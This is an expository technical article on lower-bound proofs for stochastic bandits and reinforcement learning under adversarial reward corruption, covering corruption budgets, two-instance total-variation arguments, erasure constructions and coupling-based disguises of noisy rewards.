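# How lower-bound proofs for corrupted bandits and reinforcement learning make two problems look the same

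## Bandits, corruption budgets and the logic of a two-instance lower bound

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An algorithm, called the learner, chooses one of K actions, or arms, in each of T rounds. It then receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution specific to that arm. The learner does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson on medical trials, and the name to a two-lever slot machine that researchers used in the 1950s to study how people learn. Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, set prices and recommend news.

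An instance is one fully specified problem, with a reward distribution for every arm. Arm i has mean reward μ_i and gap Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, where μ* is the largest mean. Regret is the total expected reward a learner loses compared with always playing the best arm. Playing an arm with gap 0.2 a thousand times, for example, adds 200 to the regret. With K arms and T rounds, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T on any fixed instance, and to about √(KT) on the worst instance for a given T.

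A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state to the bandit problem. The learner's action determines the reward and the probability of moving to each next state. Learning in an unknown MDP is called reinforcement learning. The learner compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every state, and its regret is the reward it loses relative to the best policy. If the process restarts at fixed intervals, one can treat each episode between restarts as a round and each policy as an arm. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework of this kind, in which the learner picks a decision each round and observes a draw from a distribution that depends on that decision. Bandits and reinforcement learning are both special cases.

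*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corrupted version of the bandit problem. Earlier theory had mostly assumed either that rewards come from fixed distributions or that an adversary chooses them freely. Click fraud falls between these cases. Most clicks on an advert follow a stable pattern, but a bot can trigger the advert repeatedly without clicking, making it look worse than a competitor's. Standard algorithms are vulnerable to this because they base most of their decisions on a short early phase of exploration. Active arm elimination, for example, permanently discards an arm once it looks clearly worse than another, so an adversary who corrupts only the first O(log T) rounds can make it discard the best arm.

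### The order of play

A round in the model of Lykouris and colleagues has four steps.

1. The learner picks a probability distribution over the arms.
2. Nature draws a true reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, who sees the true rewards, the history and the learner's distribution, sets a reported reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws its arm and sees the reported reward of that arm only.

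This adversary knows the odds but not the draw. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study the opposite order: the learner pulls an arm, the arm generates a reward, and the adversary looks at both before choosing what the learner will see. An adversary who moves after the pull is a strong adversary, and one who must commit before it is a weak adversary. (Terminology varies. Wang and colleagues call the one who commits before the pull "medium", and keep "weak" for an adversary who ignores the history altogether.)

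The order of play changes how much corruption an attack requires. Suppose the adversary wants the best arm to look mediocre for the whole run. A strong adversary needs to corrupt rewards only in rounds when the learner plays that arm, and a deceived learner plays it rarely. Wang and colleagues note that the total corruption may be as low as O(log T), or some power of T below one, depending on the algorithm. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will play the arm, so it has to corrupt that arm's reward in all T rounds, which takes total corruption of order T. Randomising therefore protects a learner only against a weak adversary.

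### Three ways to count corruption

Let c_t(i) be the reported reward of arm i in round t minus its true reward, and let a_t be the arm the learner plays. The count that goes with a strong adversary adds up the changes on played arms:

C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)|.

The count that goes with a weak adversary adds up the largest change in each round, whether or not the learner plays the arm in question:

C∞ = Σ_t max_i |c_t(i)|.

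C never exceeds C∞. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the order of play and the way corruption is counted describe the same distinction. A strong adversary can be treated as listing, before the pull, the change it would make for each arm. The learner's choice then selects one entry, and only that entry counts toward the adversary's corruption.

Liu and colleagues also prove that deterministic algorithms lack this protection in linear bandits, where each arm is a vector of d features and its mean reward is a linear function of them. A suitable randomised algorithm can limit the damage from corruption to about √d·C∞, but any deterministic algorithm must suffer damage of order d·C∞ on some instance, because an adversary who can predict the next arm doesn't need to corrupt the others.

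The remaining way to count corruption caps the share ε of observations that the adversary may replace, regardless of the size of the changes. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, describe two versions from earlier work. In one, each round is contaminated independently with a fixed probability. In the other, the adversary chooses the rounds, but the corrupted share of the rounds so far may never exceed a fixed fraction. Converting a share into a budget is easy when rewards lie in [0, 1], since replacing εT observations changes the rewards by at most εT in total. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) similarly extends its guarantees to the fractional model, given a cap on the change in any one corrupted round. A budget cannot be converted into a share in the same way, because with T = 10,000 and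 C = 100, an adversary can either rewrite a hundred rewards completely or shift all ten thousand by 0.01.

Papers also differ on whether the corruption cap must hold in every run. Lykouris and colleagues require it to hold for every realisation of the randomness, and Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, require it to hold with probability one. Gupta and colleagues fix no cap and state their regret bound in terms of the corruption that occurred. One of the lower bounds in *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) uses a budget that holds only on average over a random draw of the environment. An adversary with such a budget can exceed it in some runs, so an impossibility result that relies on such an adversary is weaker than one whose adversary never exceeds its budget.

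### Which rewards count towards regret

Lykouris and colleagues define regret as the total reported reward of the best single arm in hindsight minus the total reported reward the learner collected. This makes sense if the learner actually receives the reported rewards, but less sense for spam or fake reviews. Lykouris and colleagues treat regret on true rewards as an extension of their model. Later work has largely moved to true rewards, including papers by Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, as well as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026).

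Pseudo-regret replaces realised rewards by their means. On true rewards its expected value is

R = E[ Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t}) ],

where the expectation runs over the rewards, the adversary and the learner's own coin flips. Expected realised regret is never smaller than R, because the best arm in hindsight may have had good luck on top of a good mean. A lower bound on R is therefore also a lower bound on expected realised regret, and the proofs below bound R.

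Under the weak count, switching between true and reported rewards changes the total reward of any arm, and of the learner, by at most C∞, so the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C∞. This difference doesn't matter in an upper bound that already contains a term of that order, but it can cancel a lower bound of the same order. More fundamentally, if the adversary gives all K reported rewards the same joint law in two different instances, the learner's regret on reported rewards has the same law in both, and comparing the instances proves nothing. Regret on true rewards can still differ, because the same behaviour can be right in one instance and cause large regret in the other.

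### Total variation distance

The transcript is everything the learner sees during the run, namely its own actions, the reported rewards and, in an MDP, the states. The algorithm, the instance and the adversary together determine the transcript's probability distribution, and lower-bound proofs compare two such distributions.

The total variation distance between laws P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

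TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

*Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) uses this definition for the laws of full transcripts in a linear bandit without corruption. The distance is 0 when the laws coincide and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Between one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.1. For a hundred flips of each coin it is roughly 0.7, which is the difference between the two coins' probabilities of giving at least 56 heads.

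TV also measures how well anyone can guess the source of the data. Suppose a statistician sees one draw and must name P or Q. The probability of naming Q when P is true plus the probability of naming P when Q is true is at least 1 − TV. Naming whichever distribution makes the draw more likely achieves this minimum.

### The two-instance inequality

A two-instance lower bound compares two pairs, each consisting of an instance and an adversary who stays within budget. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* makes this pairing explicit by defining an environment as a triple of unknown function, corruption budget and corruption strategy. The two adversaries need not corrupt the same amount. In one of the paper's proofs, the first environment has a function with constant value 0.5 and no corruption. In the second, the function has constant value 1, and the adversary corrupts the response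 to any query above 0.5 until the budget runs out.

In the first bandit instance, arm 1 is best and every other arm is worse by at least Δ. In the second, a different arm is best and arm 1 is worse than it by at least Δ. Let P and P′ be the distributions of the transcript in the first and second instances, and let R and R′ be the corresponding regrets. Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner plays arm 1, and let E be the event that N > T/2.

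In the first instance, if E fails, the learner has spent at least half the rounds on arms that cost Δ or more each. Hence

R ≥ (ΔT/2) · P(not E).

In the second instance, if E happens, the learner has spent more than half the rounds on arm 1, which is now a mistake. Hence

R′ ≥ (ΔT/2) · P′(E).

Adding the two gives

R + R′ ≥ (ΔT/2) · [1 − P(E) + P′(E)] ≥ (ΔT/2)(1 − TV(P, P′)),

because P(E) − P′(E) cannot exceed the total variation distance. At least one of the two regrets is then no smaller than (ΔT/4)(1 − TV). The step from error probabilities to 1 − TV is standard, and *Towards Fundamental Limits of Multi-armed Bandits with Random Walk Feedback* (2020) writes it out in the same form for a different kind of bandit. Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same half-the-rounds event but bound the two probabilities through KL divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio, which is often easier to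 compute when the transcripts differ a little.

The half-the-rounds event loses a factor of two in the bound. Since N lies between 0 and T, its expected values under P and P′ differ by at most T·TV, and using these expectations directly gives R + R′ ≥ ΔT(1 − TV). But the event also shows that in one of the two instances the learner's pseudo-regret reaches ΔT/2 with probability at least (1 − TV)/2, so a few runs with very large regret cannot account for the whole bound. In an MDP, many policies choose the same action at the state that matters, so the event must be defined by the number of episodes in which the learner takes a particular action there.

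An adversary seldom has enough budget to disguise an instance for all T rounds. Each round adds zero or more to regret on the true means, so regret over the first m rounds is a lower bound on total regret, and the inequality can be used with m in place of T. If the disguise uses at most b of the budget per round, a budget of C covers m = C/b rounds (assuming that is no more than T). If the disguise makes the transcripts identical over those rounds, regret on at least one of the two instances is at least ΔC/(4b). A disguise that uses about Δ per round therefore forces regret of order C, which is usually the source of a linear dependence on the budget.

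Lattimore and Szepesvári name two conditions for a good pair of instances: competition, meaning that behaviour which is good in one instance is bad in the other, and similarity, meaning that the learner cannot reliably tell the instances apart. Without an adversary the two conditions conflict, because a larger gap Δ increases the regret from a mistake but also makes the instances easier to distinguish. The best compromise in their proof has Δ of order √(K/T), which gives regret of at least √((K−1)T)/27 for bandits with Gaussian noise. An adversary can use its corruption budget to make the instances look similar, so the gap can stay large.

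### Why identical transcripts leave no way out

When TV = 0, the inequality becomes R + R′ ≥ ΔT/2, which doesn't depend on the algorithm. Any bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, possibly using private randomness. Before round 1 the history is empty in both environments, so the first action has the same distribution in both. Suppose that in every round the reported reward, given the history and the action, also has the same distribution in both. Then the history after round 1 has the same distribution in both environments, and by the same argument so does the history after every later round.

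The bound holds for any function from histories to actions, including functions that no computer could evaluate. Telling the learner T, the budget, and full descriptions of both instances and both adversaries would not help, because it still would not know which instance it faces. Private randomness carries no information about this either, but it can increase the corruption needed to make the two environments look the same. Against a weak adversary, this may push the required corruption over budget, in which case the proof does not apply. Otherwise, a learner can avoid the bound only if it gets information from outside the transcript, such as a few rewards that the adversary cannot corrupt, or if some assumption rules out one of the two instances.

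### Bounds for every algorithm and bounds for some

The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve over a given class of environments. To prove that it is at least L, one must show that every algorithm has regret at least L in some environment in the class, which may depend on the algorithm. In the proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári, the second instance improves the arm that the given algorithm plays least in expectation in the first. Wang and colleagues prove a minimax bound for strong adversaries, showing that whenever T > KC, every algorithm incurs regret of order KC under some attack with budget C. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) constructs instances with smallest gap Δ_min on which every policy incurs regret of order min{√T, √(C/Δ_min)} once C and T are large enough.

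Other lower bounds apply only to algorithms that already have some guarantee. A lower bound for a single instance needs a condition of this kind, because the policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret wherever arm 1 is best. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore consider only consistent policies, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every instance in the class. Conditional results on corruption also assume a guarantee. Wang and colleagues adapt one such result from earlier work: if an algorithm has regret R_T without corruption, then a strong adversary with a budget of order R_T can force it to have regret linear in T. An algorithm with a guarantee of the form T^α + C^β, for α between 1/2 and 1, must therefore have β ≥ 1/α, because when C is about T^α the guarantee has to allow regret of order T, so αβ must be at least 1. If the algorithm has √T regret on clean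 data, the corruption term in its guarantee must be at least C². An algorithm with higher regret on clean data may have a smaller corruption term.

Whether the learner knows the corruption budget C is another such condition. A lower bound for learners that do not know C may not hold for learners that do, so *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* proves separate lower bounds for the two cases.

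The main lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues is also conditional. It applies to algorithms whose pseudo-regret is at most a constant times log(T)/Δ on every uncorrupted two-arm instance. For any such algorithm, they show that regret reaches order C with constant probability at some corruption level C between two small powers of T. The theorem needs some condition because it measures regret on reported rewards. Algorithms for fully adversarial bandits keep that regret near √(KT) against any weak adversary, so no bound of order C could hold for every algorithm once C is much larger than √(KT). When regret is measured on true rewards instead, Lykouris and colleagues observe that a loss linear in C is unavoidable however the algorithm performs on clean data.

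## Proofs that erase the reward signal in problems without noise

An adversary can make two instances indistinguishable by reporting the same reward for every arm. The argument is simplest without noise, because each arm's reward is then fixed and the adversary knows exactly how much it must change the reward to hide the difference.

### Two arms and a hidden sign

Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In the first C rounds the adversary makes the arms look identical, so the learner can only guess. Each guess loses half a unit of reward on average, so the regret on true rewards is C/2.

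*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a version with a single unknown parameter θ, which is either 1 or −1. Arm 1 always gives a reward of θ and arm 2 always gives −θ, so rewards here run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The best arm is arm 1 when θ = 1 and arm 2 when θ = −1, and the gap is 2 either way. The proof has four steps.

1. Whichever arm the learner pulls, the adversary changes the reward to 0. This costs 1 per round.
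2. The adversary continues for ⌊C⌋ rounds (C rounded down) and then stops.
3. During those rounds the learner sees only zeros under both values of θ, so the transcripts have the same distribution and their total variation distance is 0.
4. Every pull is wrong for exactly one value of θ, and costs 2 there. The two regrets therefore add up to 2⌊C⌋, and at least one of them is ⌊C⌋ or more.

Once the adversary stops, a single pull reveals θ and the learner can avoid further loss, so the bound stays at order C no matter how long the run lasts.

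The factor of two between ⌊C⌋ and C/2 depends on which rewards the adversary reports. If the arms give rewards of 1 and 0, a weak adversary that reports 0 for both uses 1 unit of its corruption budget per round to hide a gap of 1. Reporting 1/2 for both would use only 1/2 unit per round, so the same budget would last twice as long. With rewards of 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0, so erasing the rewards already hides the gap with the least corruption.

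In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the same erasure in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees some information about each round before acting. They draw the sign that determines the better arm at random. Because every reported reward is zero, the history is independent of the sign, and each pull is wrong with probability one half whether or not the learner randomises. Averaged over the two signs, regret equals half the gap times the number of erased rounds, so one of the signs gives at least that much regret.

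Both arms have non-zero rewards in the θ = ±1 construction, so the adversary has to corrupt the reward of every pull. Seeing the learner's action first therefore doesn't help a strong adversary, and the order-C bound holds against both strong and weak adversaries. It also holds in some problems that are otherwise easy to learn. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* considers contexts so varied that a greedy learner does well without deliberate exploration. An adversary can still shift every mean reward to zero for ⌊C⌋ rounds without changing the noise, so the learner learns nothing about θ in those rounds. Regret is then of order C if, in every round, some constant fraction of the arms (say 1 per cent) is worse than the best arm by at least a constant amount.

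### Hiding one good arm among K

A strong adversary can do more damage when there are many arms. The construction has K instances. In instance k, arm k always gives a reward of ε and every other arm always gives 0, where ε is between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner pulls arm k, the adversary changes the reward from ε to 0, and otherwise does nothing. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses this construction with ε = 1 and the d coordinate directions of a linear bandit as the arms, so pulling one arm gives no information about the others. Wang and colleagues use a general ε.

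The adversary has enough budget to hide arm k for n = ⌊C/ε⌋ pulls, and the learner sees only zeros until then. The adversary uses none of its budget when the learner pulls a wrong arm, although only those pulls produce regret. A learner that spreads its pulls evenly makes K − 1 wrong pulls for every correct one, so each unit of budget causes about K − 1 units of regret.

Wang and colleagues count the pulls after n⌊K/2⌋ rounds. At most ⌊K/2⌋ arms can have received n or more pulls by then, so at least half the arms have received fewer. If the good arm is among these, the learner has never seen a non-zero reward, and at most n of its pulls were correct. The regret is then at least

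ε · (n⌊K/2⌋ − n) = nε(⌊K/2⌋ − 1).

With K = 10, C = 50 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide the good arm for 50/0.1 = 500 pulls. After 500 × 5 = 2,500 rounds, at least 2,000 pulls have gone to wrong arms. Each of these adds 0.1 to the regret, so the regret is at least 200.

The product nε is C, apart from rounding, so ε drops out of the bound. A smaller ε makes each wrong pull cheaper, but it also lets the adversary hide the arm for proportionally longer. The same calculation for other values of ε, with K = 10 and C = 50, gives:

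| ε | Pulls for which the best arm stays hidden | Rounds | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 200 |

Only the number of rounds changes. Wang and colleagues state their theorem for T > KC, which suffices for this proof if ε is at least 1/2. If ε is smaller, the proof needs about KC/(2ε) rounds. The theorem requires just one hard instance, so ε = 1 is enough. Wang and colleagues treat T ≤ KC as a trivial case, because the budget is then a constant fraction of T (for fixed K) and the regret is linear.

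Because of the cancellation, this construction also gives no support for a corruption term that grows as the gap shrinks, such as the C/Δ_i terms in Lykouris and colleagues' guarantee for a known budget.

The formula gives zero for K = 2 and K = 3, because ⌊K/2⌋ − 1 = 0. The two-arm proof and the averaging argument below both cover those cases.

### Fixing the instance in advance

The K-instance proof picks the good arm based on which arms the learner neglected, which is legitimate when the learner is deterministic. One can feed the learner zeros for n⌊K/2⌋ rounds, find an arm that it pulls fewer than n times, and make that arm the good one. On the resulting instance, the learner receives the same zeros and makes the same pulls. The instance depends on the learner, which a minimax lower bound allows, but not on anything random.

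A randomised learner may neglect different arms in different runs, so an instance that is hard in one run may be easy in another. The lower bound needs an instance fixed before the learner makes its random choices. The published proofs omit this step, but it is easy to add.

Suppose k is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the learner's randomness. In any run where the learner sees only zeros, at least half the arms receive fewer than n pulls, so arm k is one of them with probability at least 1/2. This probability is an average over the K instances, so it is at least 1/2 for some fixed instance. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states its theorem in this form, as regret of order dC with probability at least 1/2. In the numerical example, the learner's regret on some fixed instance is at least 200 with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret on that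 instance is at least 100.

A more careful average gives a better constant. Suppose that T ≥ K(n + 1).

1. Fix the learner's coin tosses and feed it zeros. This determines its whole sequence of pulls.
2. Rank the arms by the round in which each receives its pull number n + 1, placing any arm that never gets that many pulls at the end.
3. If the good arm has rank j, the j − 1 arms ahead of it have each received at least n + 1 pulls before the learner sees its first non-zero reward. The learner has therefore made at least (j − 1)(n + 1) wrong pulls. (An arm that never reaches n + 1 pulls satisfies the same bound, because at least T − n pulls went elsewhere.)
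4. Averaged over the K possible good arms, the number of wrong pulls is at least (K − 1)(n + 1)/2.
5. Each wrong pull costs ε, and (n + 1)ε is greater than C. The average regret therefore exceeds C(K − 1)/2.

The last inequality holds for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it also holds in expectation. At least one fixed instance therefore has expected regret above C(K − 1)/2. For K = 2 this bound is C/2, the figure Lykouris and colleagues give.

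With K = 10, C = 50 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4.5 × 501 × 0.1, or about 225, for runs of at least 5,010 rounds. The constant cannot be improved for this adversary, because a learner that tries the arms in random order, and leaves each one after 501 pulls without a reward, has exactly that expected regret. Against a deterministic learner, one can make the good arm the last to reach 501 pulls, which raises the regret to about 450. Randomising can therefore halve the regret that a strong adversary causes, but the factor of K remains.

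### Why a weak adversary loses the factor K

A weak adversary has to use ε of its budget in every round to hide arm k, because the learner might pull it at any time. It can therefore hide the arm for n rounds instead of n pulls, and the regret over those rounds cannot exceed nε, which is at most C. In the example, the budget runs out after 500 rounds. Each of those pulls is wrong in nine of the ten instances, so the regret averages 45.

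The learner sees the same zeros in both cases, and only the amount of corruption differs. If the learner pulls arms uniformly at random, it pulls arm k once every K rounds on average. To hide the reward from one such pull, a weak adversary needs Kε of corruption on average, while a strong adversary needs ε.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* gives two reasons why one cannot treat strong corruption as an adversary's choice of the true rewards. The corruption can depend on the action the learner took, and regret is measured on clean rewards. Only the second reason matters for the learner's observations and regret when the adversary erases the reward signal. If all the true rewards were zero, the learner would see the same transcript, but its regret would be zero because no arm would be better than any other.

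A cleverer weak attack cannot force the factor K on every randomised learner, because, as Liu and colleagues note, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits already achieves regret of about √(KT) + C∞. Wang and colleagues report that when the learner knows the budget, the unavoidable extra regret is of order KC under a strong adversary and of order C under a weak one.

A deterministic learner doesn't benefit from this separation, because a weak adversary can predict its next pull. As in the linear bandits of Liu and colleagues, the adversary then uses up its corruption budget only when that pull is arm k, so the K instances again give regret of order KC.

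### Adding the cost of noise

Without an adversary, the learner can solve any of the K noiseless instances by pulling each arm once and seeing which gives the highest reward, with a total regret of at most (K − 1)ε. The erasure proof therefore accounts for none of the regret that comes from averaging out noise, which is of order √(KT) on the worst instance.

Noise also stops ε from cancelling. Suppose every arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 1/2 + ε for the good arm and 1/2 for the others. An adversary could still hide the good arm by reporting 0 after every pull, but it would have to remove about half a unit of reward per pull on average, even from the other arms. Its budget would last roughly 2C rounds, and the regret over those rounds would be at most about 2Cε. To recover a bound of order C or KC, the proof needs an adversary that changes only the part of the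 reward that distinguishes the instances, which requires a coupling between noisy rewards.

One can still account for both kinds of regret by proving the two bounds on different instances. The √(KT) bound, which Wang and colleagues take from Lattimore and Szepesvári, comes from noisy instances with no corruption at all. Erasure gives order KC on a noiseless instance. A minimax bound over all instances with rewards in [0, 1] and all adversaries with budget C covers both cases, because an adversary may leave its budget unspent. Every algorithm's worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of the two bounds. Since max{u, v} ≥ (u + v)/2, Wang and colleagues conclude that it is at least of order

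√(KT) + KC.

Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when T = KC², which is 25,000 for K = 10 and C = 50. The corruption term is larger in shorter runs and the noise term in longer ones.

In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) study a related problem in which an oblivious adversary fixes the true rewards in advance and an attacker corrupts the reward of the selected arm. They prove a lower bound that holds even when the learner knows the attacker's budget, and Liu and colleagues describe the same rate, √(KT) + KC, as tight in this setting.

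Zhang and Wang combine their bounds in the same way. In their problem, the learner may favour one arm over another only if the favoured arm's true expected reward is higher. In the linear case, this fairness requirement raises the uncorrupted minimax regret from order log T to order log² T. Combining that bound with the two-arm erasure gives a lower bound of order log² T + C.

The sum doesn't mean that the learner incurs both amounts of regret on a single instance. This hardly matters for worst-case rates, because the sum is at most twice the maximum, but it does matter for bounds on a fixed instance. Wang and colleagues also combine KC with the classical Σ log T/Δ_i-order lower bound for consistent algorithms, by adding two asymptotic inequalities and halving the result. If C stays fixed while T grows, KC/log T tends to zero, and the combined inequality follows from the classical bound alone.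 If C grows with T, both inequalities would have to hold on the same instance, but the logarithmic bound relies on noise and the erasure proof assumes there is none. Proving that both amounts of regret can arise together would require an attack that works on noisy rewards.

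## Coupling noisy rewards and keeping within the budget

When rewards are noisy, an adversary can hide a good arm by making its reported rewards follow the same distribution as a bad arm's. Because the bad arm is noisy too, the adversary can leave the noise in place and remove only the difference between the arms. It does this with a coupling, a joint construction of two random variables that preserves each one's distribution. Here the variables are the good arm's true reward R and a fake reward Y with the bad arm's distribution. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the adversary reports Y, which uses |R − Y| of its corruption budget.

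### Thinning rewards of 0 and 1

Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p₊ and the bad arm with a lower probability p₋. Both otherwise give 0. The adversary leaves every 0 from the good arm unchanged. It keeps each 1 with probability p₋/p₊ and otherwise changes it to 0. Under this procedure, called thinning, the learner sees a 1 from the good arm with probability p₊ × (p₋/p₊) = p₋, the same as from the bad arm.

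With p₊ = 0.6 and p₋ = 0.5, the adversary keeps each reward of 1 with probability 5/6 and otherwise changes it to 0. On each pull, it therefore changes the reward with probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. Each change uses 1 unit of the budget, so the adversary uses 0.1 units per pull in expectation. In general, this amount is p₊ − p₋, the gap between the two arms' mean rewards.

Kim and colleagues give thinning rules for two other kinds of reward. One is an average of n outcomes, such as an advert's click-through rate over n impressions. The adversary thins each success independently, so the number of successes follows the bad arm's binomial distribution. The expected corruption is still p₊ − p₋ for any n, but the actual corruption varies less as n grows. It is either 0 or 1 when n = 1, and nearly always close to p₊ − p₋ when n is large.

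The other kind is a Poisson count, such as the number of orders in an hour. If the good arm has rate μ₊ and the bad arm μ₋, the adversary keeps each of the good arm's events with probability μ₋/μ₊. The result is a Poisson count with rate μ₋. Poisson counts have no upper limit, so hiding one unusually large reward can take more corruption than the whole budget allows.

### Matching percentiles

A more general method works for any pair of reward distributions and is the same as thinning when rewards are 0 or 1. The adversary finds the percentile of the true reward in the good arm's distribution and reports the reward at the same percentile of the bad arm's distribution. Percentiles of random draws are uniformly distributed, so the report follows the bad arm's distribution. If both arms have normally distributed rewards with equal variance, the adversary subtracts the gap from every reward.

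When rewards take only a few values, each value covers a range of percentiles. A 1 from an arm with success probability 0.6 covers the 40th to the 100th percentile. Kim and colleagues let the adversary pick a percentile at random from that range. An arm with success probability 0.5 gives a 1 only above the 50th percentile, so the adversary keeps the 1 with probability 50/60 = 5/6, as before.

To write this as a formula, let F₊ and F₋ be the cumulative distribution functions of the two arms, let F₊(r−) be the probability that the good arm's reward is strictly below r, and let V be a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The adversary computes

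U = F₊(R−) + V · [F₊(R) − F₊(R−)],  Y = F₋⁻¹(U).

The amount of corruption is easiest to calculate when the good arm stochastically dominates the bad one, meaning that its reward is at least as high at every percentile. The adversary then never raises a reward, so |R − Y| equals R − Y, and the expected amount of corruption is the difference in means, Δ. Dominance holds for every pair of reward distributions in Kim and colleagues' proof, because the likelihood ratio of the good arm to the bad arm increases with the reward. Their family of distributions includes Bernoulli, Poisson and normal rewards.

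### The cheapest possible disguise

No other replacement can have a lower expected cost, because

E|R − Y| ≥ E[R] − E[Y] = Δ

for any fake reward with the bad arm's mean. The inequality holds whether or not the rest of the fake distribution is right.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. *Coupling and Applications* (2010) compares a coupling to a plan for transporting goods, with the Wasserstein distance as the cost of the cheapest plan. For distributions on the real line, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that matching percentiles is always an optimal plan, with or without dominance. The distance equals the difference in means under dominance, as *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) shows, but it can be much larger otherwise.

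Some budgets count the altered rounds, regardless of how much each reward changes. The expected budget use per pull is then the probability that Y differs from R, and its minimum is the total variation distance between the two reward distributions. The adversary achieves this minimum by keeping a reward r with probability min{1, p₋(r)/p₊(r)}, where p₊ and p₋ are now the probability functions or densities of the good and bad arms. Otherwise it draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max{0, p₋ − p₊}. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is thinning again.

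The two costs can differ a lot, even when the difference in means is the same:

| Good arm | Bad arm | Difference in means | Smallest expected change per pull | Smallest share of pulls altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Normal, mean 0.1, variance 1 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

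In the normal case, subtracting 0.1 from every reward minimises the total change but alters every round. An adversary whose budget counts altered rounds can leave 96 per cent of the rewards unchanged, but it must then lower the rest by about 2.5 on average to reduce the mean by 0.1. In the last row, the means are close but the distributions are not, so the disguise uses a lot of either budget. A lower-bound proof therefore needs arms with similar reward distributions as well as similar means.

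The two budgets are equal when every change has size 1, as in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024). In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one is preferred. The adversary sees the pair and the true preference label, and may flip the label.

Here the number of flips the adversary needs depends on preference probabilities, while regret depends on the underlying rewards. A link function converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. If its slope is κ, a reward gap of Δ shifts that probability by only κΔ, so the adversary can hide the gap with κΔ flips per comparison on average. Each flip then hides about 1/κ units of regret. This agrees with the lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/κ that Di and colleagues prove for d features and a link function of constant slope κ.

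### What the adversary must know when it acts

The adversary has to compute the fake reward Y during the round, from the true reward R, the learner's action, the history and its own random numbers. Kim and colleagues' adversary is strong, so it has all of these. It can therefore carry out any coupling by drawing Y from the conditional distribution of Y given R.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the adversary needs to see the true reward before choosing its change c. Otherwise, both 0 + c and 1 + c would have to be rewards that an arm can give, which is possible only if c = 0. With normal rewards of equal variance, the adversary can subtract Δ without seeing the true reward.

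The fake reward must also have the right distribution given everything the learner has seen so far. Deleting every sixth 1 removes the same share of ones as keeping each 1 independently with probability p₋/p₊ = 5/6, but it leaves a pattern. After every fifth reported 1, the adversary deletes the next true 1, so the learner waits longer than usual for another and could detect this over a long run. If the adversary instead draws a fresh random number for each reward, this pattern doesn't arise, and the transcripts have the same distribution in every instance by the round-by-round argument for identical transcripts.

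Finally, the adversary cannot attack only in runs where the total corruption will be at most C, because that total depends on later rewards and actions, which the adversary cannot foresee.

### Average spending and a budget for every run

A coupling controls the expected corruption, but the adversary must stay within its budget in every run. Suppose the adversary thins 1,000 rewards from an arm with a gap of 0.1. The total corruption has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it would exceed a budget of 100 in nearly half of all runs.

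The learner's behaviour is a larger source of variation. If a learner picks one of ten arms at random and plays it throughout, it pulls the good arm either T times or never, so the number of pulls is always far from its average of T/10.

The adversary can deal with both problems by planning to spend well below C on average and stopping before any change that would take it over the budget. The analysis compares it with an unlimited adversary that uses the same random numbers but never stops. The two adversaries behave identically in every run where the unlimited one spends at most C, so the total variation distance between their transcript distributions is at most the probability that the unlimited adversary spends more than C.

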